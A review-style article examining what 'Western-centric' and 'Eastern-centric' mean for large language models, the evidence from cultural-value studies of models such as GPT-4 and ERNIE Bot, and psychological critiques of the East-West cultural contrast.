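# Western-centric and Eastern-centric language models: the labels, the evidence and the critics

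## What "Western-centric" and "Eastern-centric" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI, and ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese search company Baidu, run on such models. A model learns from human writing and corrections, so its answers on family, work, religion or politics tend to resemble the views of some people more than others. Researchers and journalists often call a model "Western-centric" if they think it reflects Western, usually American, data and values, and "Eastern-centric" if they think it reflects Eastern ones. In practice, models called Western-centric nearly always come from US companies, and those called Eastern-centric from Chinese ones.

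Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) use both labels in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*. They describe their Eastern-centric model as the product of a major Chinese technology company, trained mostly on Chinese text and tuned for the Chinese cultural context. This description covers who made the model, what it learned from and whom it is for. They then measured whose values its answers resemble and attributed the result to the training text. Because they compared only one model of each kind, the result could have come instead from who made the model or whom it was tuned for. These four properties often go together, but they don't have to, because of how developers build models.

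### How a model gets its tendencies

Training starts with the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next word, and the training software adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. This stage includes no explicit instruction about what is right or polite, so the model learns whatever regularities the text contains. If most of the weddings in the corpus are American, an American wedding becomes the most likely continuation of a sentence about a wedding. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half the text on the web is in English, and gives this as one probable source of American values in models.

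Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example conversations. They then typically ask human raters to compare answers to the same question, and train the model towards the kind of answer the raters prefer. The model's answers therefore reflect both the raters' tastes and the company's instructions to them. Developers can also shape answers with written rules. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, sets out the values and behaviour it wants in *Claude's Constitution*, a long public document that Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say plays a crucial role in training. Fortune (2026) explained that the model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers, so the company does not rely solely on human feedback. Governments can impose rules too. The Chinese government, for example, requires domestic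 models to embed socialist values.

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to tag cultural content in millions of items from public datasets for different stages of training. The tagger found it in 65% of items from a pretraining set, 12% from a set of instructions, 18% from a set for aligning answers with preferences and under 1% from a set of mostly mathematical reasoning problems. The drop after pretraining is probably real, but the figures are rough. The pretraining sample was spread far more evenly across languages than the web is, and human annotators often disagreed with one another and with the tagger about what counts as cultural.

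A small share of cultural text can still have a large effect. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open-weight models before and after post-training. They gave each model short stories about a clash between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had strayed over its border, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's country, but Qwen was the only Chinese model to end up clearly pro-China. The study tested only seven small models, and a forced choice may not reveal a preference that a model already has before post-training. Still, the Qwen result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a Chinese-heavy corpus alone can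 make a model favour China.

The last influence comes at deployment, when whoever runs the service can add a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Using such instructions to change the culture that the answers express is called cultural prompting, the subject of *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025). A service can also filter questions and answers. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, Chinese developers apply the limits required by national law both in training and through such filters. People who download a model and run it on their own computers avoid the service's filters, but the model still reflects the limits applied in training.

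People can download a model only if it is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the learned parameters so that others can run and alter it. If someone trains such a model further, the result is a derived model. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the "student" may absorb the values of its "teacher". Many models have mixed origins of this sort.

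### Comparing a model's answers with people's

Much of the vocabulary for cultural values comes from cross-cultural psychology, especially the work of Geert Hofstede. Two of his scales recur in studies of language models. Individualism-collectivism measures how far people put personal goals before those of their group. Power distance measures how far the less powerful members of a society accept that power is shared unequally. Fenech-Borg and colleagues tested individualism-collectivism with dilemmas such as one in which a software engineer can lead a project that might define her career, but her team needs help to meet a deadline. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, recommended putting the project first, while ERNIE Bot recommended putting the team first. To test power distance, they used scenes such as a junior employee openly challenging a manager in a meeting.

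The usual method is to give the model a values survey and compare its answers with those of people in various countries. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) used ten questions about topics such as the importance of God, trust in other people and whether abortion is justifiable. A standard statistical procedure turns the ten answers into two coordinates. One runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, well-being), and the other from traditional to secular values. Each country and each model becomes a point on a map, and the straight-line distance between two points measures how much their answers differ.

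OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. When the researchers told it to answer as an average person born and living in Jordan, its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. The same instruction for Finland raised its distance from Finland to 2.43.

Haslett and colleagues instead asked whether people and models rated the same items high and low. They rescaled each respondent's ratings around that respondent's own average, so that a habit of giving high marks to everything would not count as a shared value. Their comparison covers two countries, China and the United States, so "closer to Americans" means only closer to Americans than to Chinese respondents. On Tao and colleagues' map, the nearest country to GPT-4o was Finland, which makes that model Western but not especially American.

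Reporting these scores to two decimal places overstates their precision. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models the ten questions while varying the wording and tone of the instructions. For each model and question, they divided the combined variation from chance and rewording by the spread between models. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning that the noise was larger than the difference a researcher is trying to measure. A friendlier or more combative tone moved one model by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries on the map.

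### Four things that "centric" can refer to

Either label may refer to the country of the company or institute that released the model. This is the easiest fact to establish and the one most people go by, although joint projects complicate it. AceGPT, for example, has Saudi and Chinese makers and is meant for Arabic speakers. Nguyen and Ahmad list its origin as Saudi-Chinese, but they put it under the Middle East and North Africa in their table, which is sorted by target region or training language.

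Either label may refer to a model's training text, usually to the share of each language in the corpus. Language is only a stand-in for culture, though a very common one. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined culture; most used a region, a language or both as a stand-in. *CultureMINE* (2026), a more recent count, found that 72.8% of papers used language and 22.2% used geography.

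It may refer to the values that the model's answers resemble, which somebody has to measure with the methods just described.

The label may also refer to the users and laws the developer had in mind. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, examined six models trained or adapted for Indian users, several of them derived from American or French models. On the cultural map, the average American was closer to India than any of the six models were, at least when the researchers asked in English and without cultural prompting. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) raises the possibility that the Chinese company DeepSeek intended its model for international users, since the model's answers fit Chinese values poorly.

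The four meanings can diverge widely, as an invented case shows. A company in Shanghai trains a model on text that is 60% English, 25% Chinese, 5% Portuguese and 10% other languages. The model lands 1.2 units from the United States and 2.9 from China on the cultural map. Most of its paying users (70%) live in Brazil, and the company has fitted the product to their requests and to Brazilian law.

| What "centric" refers to | The invented model | Resulting label |
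|---|---|---|
| Maker | A company in Shanghai | Eastern-centric |
| Training text | 60% English, 25% Chinese | Western-centric |
| Values in its answers | 1.2 units from the United States, 2.9 from China | Western-centric |
| Users and laws | Mostly Brazilian | Brazilian; neither label fits well |

Even these labels are not firm. English text includes Indian newspapers and Singaporean forums. If a third of the English in the corpus came from Asia, Asian sources would supply at least 45% of the whole (20% in English and 25% in Chinese), against at most 40% for Western sources in English, and the label for the text could change from Western-centric to Eastern-centric. The label for values rests on a gap of 1.7 units, which is smaller than the largest shift Nguyen and Ahmad got by changing the tone. The labels for users and laws could change if the company started selling the model in China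 behind a new filter, even though the model's parameters would stay the same.

### Values, knowledge and political lean

Even once the meaning of "centric" is settled, the kind of answer being tested matters. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 tests of culture in language models and separates, among other things, culture as knowledge from culture as preference. Knowledge covers facts and traditions that a model can recall, such as festivals, dishes and poems. Preference covers shared moral, social and political attitudes. A test labelled cross-cultural may contain only trivia or only a values questionnaire, as *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) also points out.

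A model can answer questions about a country's customs accurately and still give opinions that most people there don't share. Sarvam-M, an Indian model in Agarwal and colleagues' study, answered 79% of the questions on Indian customs correctly. But when asked about military rule, it put 98% of its probability on "very bad", an answer that 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans chose.

Chinese models show a similar split. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, tested six Chinese and four US models on Chinese history, literature and customs. The Chinese models led by 6.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 10.7 on fill-in-the-blank questions and 16.4 on short-answer questions. The widest gap amounts to fewer than five questions, because there were only 29 short-answer questions, and some models may have trained on the answers,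 since the quiz was on the open web. The lead is still plausible. Yet on moral surveys, Haslett and colleagues found that all ten Chinese models they tested answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

Survey answers are also a limited guide to how a model behaves. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a study of English-Japanese translation, points out that a model might give questionnaire answers that favor deference to superiors and still draft a blunt email to the boss.

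AlKhamissi and colleagues group political attitudes with moral ones. But political lean, a tendency to answer in favour of one government's positions, is worth treating separately, because a government can require a model to stay silent about a massacre without caring what it says about divorce. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures and found that refusals and omissions mostly followed the provider's domestic audience. A model may therefore look Chinese on Tang poetry and Tiananmen Square but American on divorce. Political lean also takes more than one form. Bladon and Bent use stories to measure which country a model sides with, but they deliberately leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, so a model that tested as neutral could still refuse to discuss all three.

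## How the labels arose and the argument behind them

The "-centric" labels began as descriptions of training text. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (Fan, Bhosale and colleagues, 2020) used "English-centric" for translation systems trained only on sentences translated into or out of English. These systems had no examples of Chinese paired directly with French, for instance, so they translated such pairs poorly. The team, based mainly at Facebook AI, was concerned with translation quality, not values, and built a model that translates directly between any two of 100 languages. On pairs without English, it gained more than 10 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

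"Arabic-centric" followed in August 2023, when *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presented an Arabic-centric model and compared it with "English-centric" ones. A company and a university in the United Arab Emirates built the model with the US chip company Cerebras. The label meant that the developers had put Arabic first in their design, although only 29% of the pretraining corpus was Arabic. Another 59% was English and 12% was computer code. Because Arabic text was scarce, the developers supplemented the 55 billion Arabic tokens (word fragments) they had collected with about 18 billion more, machine-translated from English Wikipedia and English books, and then repeated the whole set 1.6 times. About a quarter of the Arabic text was therefore translated from English.

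In April 2024, Du, Yu and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Chinese Tiny LLM*. They called their small model, CT-LLM, the first "Chinese-centric" one because both its pretraining and fine-tuning used mainly Chinese text. The pretraining corpus held about 800 billion Chinese tokens, 300 billion English tokens and 100 billion tokens of code, making it 67% Chinese. They discussed ChatGLM, Qwen, Yi and DeepSeek, all from Chinese developers, but doubted that a Chinese-centric model already existed. ChatGLM, for example, was trained on equal parts Chinese and English. Yet other researchers soon used several of these models to represent China or the East.

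Even CT-LLM was trained partly on answers from GPT-4, an American model. In post-training, the developers used pairs of answers, one to imitate and one to avoid. For some pairs, GPT-4 generated the answer to imitate and Baichuan, a Chinese model, generated the one to avoid.

"Arabic-centric" has since taken on a cultural meaning as well. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, August 2026) describes a successor "developed in the Arab world for the Arab world". Its corpus contains more than 600 billion Arabic tokens and 1.6 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, so Arabic is still only a little over a quarter of the total. But post-training now includes Arabic poetry, cuisine, dream interpretation and questions about Islam, and the team presents the model as culturally aligned.

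### Findings of a Western lean

In *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023), Naous, Ryan and colleagues used "Western-centric" for content and corpora, not for models. They took 628 prompts, each with a gap to fill, from Arabic social media posts and collected 20,368 Arab and Western names, dishes, drinks and other items. For each gap, they compared every suitable Arab item with every suitable Western one and calculated the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the Western item the higher probability. Three Arab dishes and two Western ones make six pairs, so a model that favours the Western dish in three of them scores 50%.

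When a prompt clearly referred to Arab culture, a good model should have scored close to zero. Most scored between 40% and 60%, including some trained only on Arabic. A model that ignored culture would score about 50%, so these results are better evidence that the models failed to use the context than that they actively favoured the West. Naous and colleagues also scored six Arabic corpora and found Arabic Wikipedia the most Western-centric, mostly because many of its articles, though written in Arabic, are about Western subjects. Local news and tweets scored lowest.

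Psychologists added the term WEIRD, short for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. In 2023 Atari and colleagues compared models' answers on psychological measures with those of people in many countries. According to the review *Exploring the Frontiers of LLMs in Psychological Applications* (2024), the models' answers closely matched those of WEIRD populations, and the match weakened as populations became less WEIRD, with a correlation of -0.70 (-1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

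Not every early study found a Western lean. *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether ChatGPT has a "Western" style of thinking, which focuses on objects and categories, or an "Eastern" one, which gives more weight to context and relationships. The researchers thought its largely English training text might tilt it towards the Western style, but the same review reports that ChatGPT leaned towards the Eastern style on cognitive tasks and showed no cultural lean in its value judgments.

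The clearest examples of a Western lean came from questions in languages other than English. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked for lists of ten holidays, songs, books and the like in eleven languages. When they asked in Chinese for public holidays, ChatGPT's list included Thanksgiving, Halloween and St Patrick's Day. On average, 7.3 of the ten items fitted the culture of the language when the question was in English, but only 1.4 did in other languages. Wang and colleagues attributed this dominance of "English culture" to training data that was mostly in English. The problem grew worse over successive OpenAI models, with the average for other languages falling from 3.1 for an earlier model to 1.2 for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suggested that later models had received more safety training, mostly in English, which would make post-training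 part of the cause.

Tao and colleagues then tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. On their cultural map of 107 countries and territories, all five models fell closest to the English-speaking and Protestant European ones. They proposed three possible causes: the English wording of the questions, the training text and the values of the US-based developers. They could not separate these causes because they asked only in English and tested only one company's models.

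Later studies extended the finding to other developers. *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology* (2024) compared open models with people in 55 countries. It found that the models matched Western countries better than others, particularly those in Asia, and attributed this to English training text. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compared five models, including Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to WEIRD populations, and BLOOM, a model designed for many languages, was furthest from them. There is good evidence that OpenAI's models leaned Western in these years, but the cause is much less certain.

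### "Eastern" models as a matching class

Haslett and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence of a Western lean came from American-made models. It was therefore unclear whether a model made elsewhere would lean towards its own culture, and by 2024 China had several strong models that could be used to test this.

In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (November 2024), Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared two "Chinese" models, ERNIE Bot and ChatGLM, with two "English" ones, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. They defined a model's "cultural background" as the languages and places its training data came from. They gave all four models 472 moral scenarios in Chinese. The Chinese models leaned towards collectivist choices and the English models towards individualist ones, as the labels would suggest. But when 30 Chinese university students were given the same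 scenarios, their choices were closer to those of the English models. Haslett and colleagues object that the study in effect uses these students as a proxy for Western people, assuming that young, educated people are more individualist. Because the study had no Western respondents, it can show that the models differ but not that each resembles the people of its home culture.

That same month, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-GLOBE*, defined US and Chinese models by both developer and main training language, and expected to be able to interpret their differences in "Eastern versus Western" terms. Other researchers classified models by developer alone. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) sorts models into Chinese and "Western-developed" ones, and its Chinese group includes a DeepSeek model built on Llama, a model from the US company Meta.

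By May 2025, the label "Eastern LLMs" was in use as a counterpart to "Western LLMs". In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) asked whether models developed outside the West have their own cultural bias, just as models trained mostly on Western data may reflect Western values. He gave DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini a questionnaire with 40 short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to be in charge, and had each model rate how similar it was to each person. He predicted that DeepSeek would rate helping others and universal justice higher than the Western models would, and power and achievement lower.

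The results supported only the prediction about power and achievement, and the estimated effect was very imprecise, at -2.08 on the model's statistical scale with a 95% range from -5.28 to -0.10. DeepSeek often explained its answers by saying that, as an AI, it has no personal goals or ambitions. Segerer acknowledges that this may reflect a design choice about how a chatbot should describe itself rather than the modesty of Chinese text.

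The labels are still not standardized. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) refers to models improving "in both Western and Eastern cultures". *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares the "China-originating" DeepSeek with four "Western-trained" models, labelling the first by where it was made and the others by how they were trained. The "Eastern" models in both Segerer's and Karinshak and colleagues' comparisons are all Chinese, with none from Japan, Korea or India.

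### The "cultural gene" study

In August 2025, Fenech-Borg and colleagues made the boldest version of the claim. They proposed that a model inherits a "cultural gene" from its training text. By this they meant a consistent, measurable tendency to lean toward a particular culture's typical answers to questions about values. They described the model as a "statistical mirror" of the text it learned from and said that it does not hold values as a person does.

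Their test used 200 short prompts, or probes, half about individualism and half about power distance. The probes included dilemmas, social scenes and sentences to complete, such as one about what earns a leader the most respect in a successful company. The researchers gave each probe to GPT-4, their "Western-centric" model, and ERNIE Bot, their "Eastern-centric" one. Each answer contributed to a score from -2 to +2, where a positive number means more individualist or more accepting of unequal power. They also calculated an alignment index from 0 to 1 for how closely each model matched Hofstede's national scores for the United States and China.

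| Measure | GPT-4 | ERNIE Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism score | 1.21 | -0.89 |
| Individualism: alignment with the United States | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Individualism: alignment with China | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Power-distance score | -1.05 | 0.76 |
| Power distance: alignment with the United States | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Power distance: alignment with China | 0.53 | 0.81 |

GPT-4's answer about the software engineer, whom the researchers named Meiling, favoured her own project on the grounds that a career-defining opportunity is rare and that her growth would also benefit the company. It still suggested giving the struggling team a small, fixed amount of her time. ERNIE Bot's answer favoured the team on the grounds that the success of the collective matters more than any one person's ambition, and that loyalty and responsibility are the most valuable qualities.

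Dilemmas produced the strongest scores, averaging 1.35 in magnitude for GPT-4 and 1.02 for ERNIE Bot, while sentence completions averaged 0.89 and 0.65. Fenech-Borg and colleagues concluded that a direct conflict between values is the best way to reveal a model's priorities. Dilemmas may also exaggerate those priorities, since a model with only a slight leaning still has to choose a side.

The study compared only one Western model, GPT-4, with one Eastern model, ERNIE Bot, so it cannot support a conclusion about Western and Eastern models in general. The difference between the two was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the sample consisted of probes rather than models. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot answer these probes differently, but two American models might also differ.

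The researchers also ran each probe only once, at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the answer vary between attempts. Averaging over 100 probes evens out much of this variation, so it affects the overall scores less than individual examples, such as the advice to Meiling, which might have been different on a second try.

The paper omits several details that another team would need to repeat the study. The methods section gives only examples of the Eastern model ("e.g." ERNIE Bot or Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen). The Eastern results are all from ERNIE Bot, but the paper does not give a version. It also does not explain how free-text answers were converted into numbers, and it refers to an equation for the alignment index that does not appear. Even with the equation, the index would add little, because the United States and China are so far apart on both of Hofstede's scales that almost any measure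 of closeness would match an individualist score to the United States and a collectivist score to China.

The paper also does not state the language of the prompts, which could affect the result considerably. Wang and colleagues had tested ERNIE Bot in both English and Chinese. On a values survey in English, its answers were 0.07 units from those of people in English-speaking countries (on a map with a smaller scale than Tao and colleagues'). Its answers in Chinese were 0.18 units from its English ones, but still closer to those of people in English-speaking countries (0.11) than to those of Chinese people (0.24). On a second survey, about politics, its answers in Chinese were closer to Chinese people's. How Chinese ERNIE Bot's values look therefore depends on the language and the questionnaire. Wang and colleagues also describe its training data as comparable proportions of Chinese text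 and web pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive, which fits poorly with the "cultural gene" paper's description of a mainly Chinese corpus.

Fenech-Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two scales and two models, that Hofstede's national averages hide the variety within each country, and that they did not examine the models' internal workings. Their list of limits omits the single attempt per probe, the unstated language and the possible effect of post-training. The paper also shows signs of haste. Part of its literature review and its main table appear twice, and its reference list gives the wrong co-authors for a well-known paper on the opinions of language models. Its numbers are better read as an illustration of the claim than as strong evidence for it.

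### The argument in four premises

The "cultural gene" paper, like much of the work comparing Western and Eastern models, rests on four premises. Each could be false for its own reasons.

1. *East and West differ in their values, and a few scales capture the difference.* Surveys of people could refute this without any language model. If countries within "the East" differed from one another on individualism as much as they differed from Western countries, an average Eastern score would describe few of them. The premise would also fail if the scales did not measure anything stable, for example if people who scored as collectivist on one questionnaire scored as individualist on another.

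2. *A model's training text and its makers come mostly from one culture.* An inventory of the corpus and the development process could refute this for a given model. The count has to go beyond languages, because text in one language may be a translation from another or may mostly discuss another country. It also has to include post-training. CT-LLM meets the premise on its pretraining text but not on its preference data, some of which came from GPT-4. The premise may hold for one side of a comparison and fail for the other.

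3. *The model's answers therefore resemble those of that culture's people.* This combines a claim about resemblance with a claim about its cause. The resemblance would fail if Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, which is why a study needs human respondents from both countries. The causal claim could fail even where the resemblance holds. If two copies of a model shared the same pretraining but leaned towards different cultures after different post-training, the pretraining text could not explain the difference.

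4. *The resemblance belongs to the model, whatever language people use to question it.* To test this, researchers have to put the same questions to each model in each language. Suppose model A scores 1.0 on individualism in English and 0.2 in Chinese, while model B scores 0.2 in English and -0.6 in Chinese. Changing the language then shifts the score by 0.8, exactly as much as changing the model does, and B in English is indistinguishable from A in Chinese. A study that questioned A only in English and B only in Chinese would find a gap of 1.6, twice the difference between the models in either language.

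## Whether East and West are sound cultural categories

Psychologists were comparing Eastern and Western values decades before anyone gave a language model a questionnaire. Geert Hofstede, the Dutch psychologist who developed the individualism and power-distance scales, published his national scores in 1980, using questionnaires from IBM employees around the world. He based the individualism score on questions about work, weighing how much people valued personal time and choice against how much they valued job security and training.

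Employees of one company may not be typical of their countries, so Hofstede looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Between 1971 and 1973, while teaching at a business school in Lausanne, he surveyed 362 managers from about 30 countries who worked for other organisations. He asked them 17 questions about work goals, including some from the IBM survey. Hofstede (2002) reports in *Dimensions do not exist* that the main differences between countries appeared again. The managers all answered in English, whereas IBM's employees had answered in their own languages, so translation could not have produced the differences.

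In *Culture and the Self*, Markus and Kitayama (1991) argued that many Asian cultures treat the self as interdependent, connected to other people and concerned with fitting in, while Americans treat it as independent. In one of their experiments, American and Japanese students estimated what share of students at their university were better than them at various things. The Americans' average estimate was about 30% and the Japanese students' about 50%. The result fits the theory, because people with an independent self have more reason to see themselves as standing out. It could also reflect a Japanese habit of answering modestly.

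*Culture and systems of thought* (2001), by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, extended the contrast to reasoning. They called the Eastern style of thinking, which pays more attention to context, "holistic" and the Western style "analytic". Researchers later looked for the holistic style in ChatGPT. In one experiment, Nisbett and a colleague showed animated scenes of fish to Japanese and American participants. The Japanese participants later recalled more about the background and how the fish related to it than the Americans did.

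These experiments found differences between particular groups, typically students in the United States and students in Japan or China. Psychologists need to compare more countries to learn whether the differences hold between the East and the West more broadly.

### Comparisons across many countries

*Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) combined 50 studies that compared Americans or Canadians with people elsewhere. It treated individualism (valuing personal independence) and collectivism (feeling a duty to one's group) as separate scales, and expressed the gaps between countries' average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread. If the American average were 0.25 standard deviations higher, a randomly chosen American would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other country about 57% of the time, rising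 to about 76% with a gap of 1.

| Compared with | Individualism: American lead | Collectivism: American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.77 | -1.06 |
| Mainland China | 0.46 | -0.66 |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | -0.18 |
| India | 0.29 | -0.56 |
| Indonesia | 0.08* | -0.30 |
| South Korea | 0.39 | -0.06* |
| Japan | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Germany | 0.01* | 0.07* |

An asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero, and a minus sign means that Americans scored lower.

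Americans were much more individualist and much less collectivist than people in Taiwan and mainland China, which fits the textbook pattern. The pattern fails for Japan, the country that much of the theory was built on, where people were slightly less collectivist than Americans. Indonesians were as individualist as Americans. A plain average of mainland China, India, Indonesia and Japan would put "the East" about 0.37 above Americans on collectivism, which is little more than half the Chinese figure and has the opposite sign from the Japanese one.

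Western countries also differed among themselves. On collectivism, the regional gap between Americans and Europeans was about as large as the gap between Americans and Asians, although Germany and Poland, which had several studies each, showed no reliable difference from the United States.

The results also depended on what the questionnaires asked. Americans scored 0.49 higher than Japanese people on individualism when the scale included items about being unique, but 0.66 lower when it left them out. In mainland China, the collectivism gap was 0.98 with items about group harmony and 0.23 without them. A country's gap on one scale also barely predicted its gap on the other. A single scale from collectivist to individualist, such as the -2 to +2 scale in the "cultural gene" study, therefore combines two traits that can vary separately.

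The studies date from 1980 to 1999 and mostly involved undergraduates, who may be more individualist than their compatriots. Oyserman and colleagues could test this for Japan, where the gap with Americans in individualism was somewhat larger among other adults (0.44) than among students (0.23), though only two studies had used other adults. Relying on students may therefore understate the American-Japanese difference in individualism. It does not explain why Japan and mainland China differ so much on collectivism, because the Chinese lead over Americans was 0.74 among students and 0.52 among other adults, mostly business managers.

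Two Japanese psychologists, Takano and Osaka, had reached a similar conclusion about their own country in 1999. In *An Unsupported Common View*, they reviewed 15 studies comparing Japan and the United States and found that 14 did not support the belief that the Japanese are more collectivist. The two nationalities behaved much alike in conformity experiments, and the Japanese students were more individualist in some cooperation experiments. The one supporting study was Hofstede's, and they argued that his individualism score had little to do with individualism in the ordinary sense. The score counts wanting free time more than job training as individualist, which is an odd test of whether someone puts the group first.

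Hamamura and Takemura (2018), in *Common view by whom?*, called this conclusion misguided and criticised how Takano and Osaka had reviewed the literature. The choice of studies matters when a review covers only 15, but the larger meta-analysis, by a separate team, also found no higher collectivism in Japan, so the doubt about Japan does not depend on that one review. Vignoles (2018), in *The “common view” and the “cultural binary”*, noted that people still held the belief after two more decades of evidence that did not support it, and saw it as the model case of a much wider habit of dividing cultures into two groups.

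*Beyond the ‘east–west’ dichotomy* (Vignoles, Owe and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 2,924 students in 16 countries and then 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. A single scale from interdependent to independent did not fit the answers, so the researchers used seven. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Beyond East and West Differences* lists them, including self-reliance, self-expression, consistency and difference from others. The same group could be independent in some of these ways and interdependent in others, depending on its wealth and religious heritage as well as on how individualist its society was. Latin Americans, for example, live in societies that psychologists usually class as collectivist, yet in large surveys they tend to describe themselves as independent. The data supported some of Markus and Kitayama's predictions, but not the use of one contrast for the whole world.

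### Differences within one country

China is not culturally uniform. Talhelm, Zhang and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Large-scale psychological differences within China explained by rice versus wheat agriculture* that growing rice, which requires much labour and shared irrigation, made people more interdependent, while growing wheat made them more independent. They tested 1,162 Han Chinese people at six sites. In one task, participants chose which two of three things belong together, such as a train, a bus and a railway track. Pairing the train with the bus groups them by category, the supposedly Western choice, while pairing it with the track groups them by relationship. People from the rice-growing south chose pairs by relationship more often than people from the wheat-growing north.

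According to Scientific American's *Rice Farming Linked to Holistic Thinking*, northern Chinese people may be closer in outlook to Americans than to southern Chinese people. Rice may not be the cause, since later research on innovation in China suggests its influence is weaker. Whatever its cause, the north-south difference is a problem for anyone who speaks of "Chinese values". Talhelm also complained, in National Geographic's *What You Farm Affects Your Thinking, Study Says* (2014), that researchers chose Hong Kong or Japan to compare with the United States almost at random.

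### Why averages may still be useful

In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney criticized Hofstede's national scores, arguing among other things that a survey of IBM's subsidiaries could not measure the culture of whole nations. Hofstede replied that he had needed only comparable samples. If IBM staff in Germany and Mexico did similar jobs, the remaining differences in their answers should come from their countries. The design is reasonable, but it works only if IBM recruited from similar parts of society everywhere, and a job that was ordinary in one country may have been privileged in another.

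McSweeney (2013) also pointed out how little nationality explains about individuals. Hofstede's own figure was 4.2% of the variation in people's answers, and the 2002 meta-analysis put it at 1.2% for individualism. National averages can still differ noticeably when nationality explains this little. If the averages of two equally large populations differ by 0.42 standard deviations, nationality accounts for 4.2% of the variation between individuals. If the scores are bell-shaped, 58% of one population and 42% of the other fall on the individualist side of the midpoint. That difference helps predict which side most people in a country will take, but nationality is weak evidence of what one person wants, such as an engineer in Shanghai asking a chatbot for advice.

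This is the best defence of national scores, and several psychologists have made versions of it. Oyserman and Lee (2008) read the 2002 meta-analysis as support for the view that countries differ systematically in individualism and collectivism. Hofstede conceded that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but thought them "better than nothing" because researchers seldom have data on other units. He also agreed that his dimensions do not exist, in the sense that they are constructs, like force in physics, which are justified by explaining and predicting behaviour. To show that they do this, he listed more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and outside measures such as income inequality and spending on foreign aid.

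Nobody can judge the 400 successes on this list without knowing how many attempts failed. *Claiming too much, delivering too little* (McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou, 2016) checked one of the predictions Hofstede had often used as an illustration, about conflict in industrial relations, and found that it had no predictive power. One failure does not invalidate the other correlations, and Hofstede reported that repeat surveys usually confirmed most of his dimensions, though not always the same ones.

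Even if the defenders are right, they are defending national averages. Separate scores for China and Japan can be useful even when the average of the two is useful for neither country. Researchers who study language models can therefore keep comparing China with the United States, if they use good questionnaires, and drop the claim that the two countries represent the East and the West.

### Who benefits from the contrast

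Some critics think the contrast survives because it is convenient. The literary scholar Edward Said argued in *Orientalism* (1978) that Western writing about the Middle East and Asia had created an "Orient" that justified Western authority over it. According to Shahid's *Computational Orientalism* (2026), such writers treat varied societies as one, describe their people as passive, place them at an earlier stage of development and take Western ideas as the neutral standard for judging them. Critics have since called similar habits in writing about Asian technology, including Chinese AI, "techno-Orientalism".

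Cambridge University Press' *culture is destiny* (2024) traces "Japanese collectivism" to a Western visitor in the 1880s who repeatedly wrote that the Japanese lacked individuality. Western readers who prized individualism found this easy to accept, and the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict spread the idea through a bestseller after the Second World War. Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes, then helped the idea persist.

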